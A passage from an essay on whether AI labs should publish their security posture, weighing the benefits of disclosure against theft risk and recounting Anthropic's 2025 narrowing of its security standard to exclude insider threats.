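An effect of this size is far too small to justify publishing implementation detail. The benefit of publishing posture is about ten times the harm if pressure works against every kind of attacker, but only just exceeds it if pressure works against criminals alone. That last row could easily reverse. If a top-tier theft did ten times as much harm as a mid-tier one, publishing posture would add harm equal to 0.0076 mid-tier thefts and prevent 0.0061, doing slightly more harm than good. Someone who doubts that pressure can ever make a lab harder for states to rob should therefore expect little benefit from disclosure of any kind.

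The labs' history gives only modest grounds for hope. Anthropic's published policy in early 2025 committed it to meeting a particular security standard before releasing models above a certain capability level. In May 2025 it changed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from insiders with access to systems that process the weights, and about a week later it announced that it had met the revised standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noticed the change and criticised it publicly.

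He could do so only because Anthropic had published both versions. If the company had kept its security posture private, it could have dropped the insiders without outsiders knowing they had ever been included. Despite the criticism, Anthropic's 2026 risk reports still excluded them.

Anthropic's public commitment to reach a certain security standard may have improved its security more than the criticism did. After making the commitment, the company adopted many new security measures, but outsiders can't tell how many of them it would have adopted anyway to protect its business.

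The drawbacks Rosen lists may explain why public warnings alone have achieved so little since 2024. A lab that cuts its systems off from outside networks and restricts its researchers' access will develop models more slowly, while a rival that ignores the same warnings will not slow down. Neuberger's answer was that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The breach notification laws had an advantage over a newspaper story because they also bound a company's competitors.
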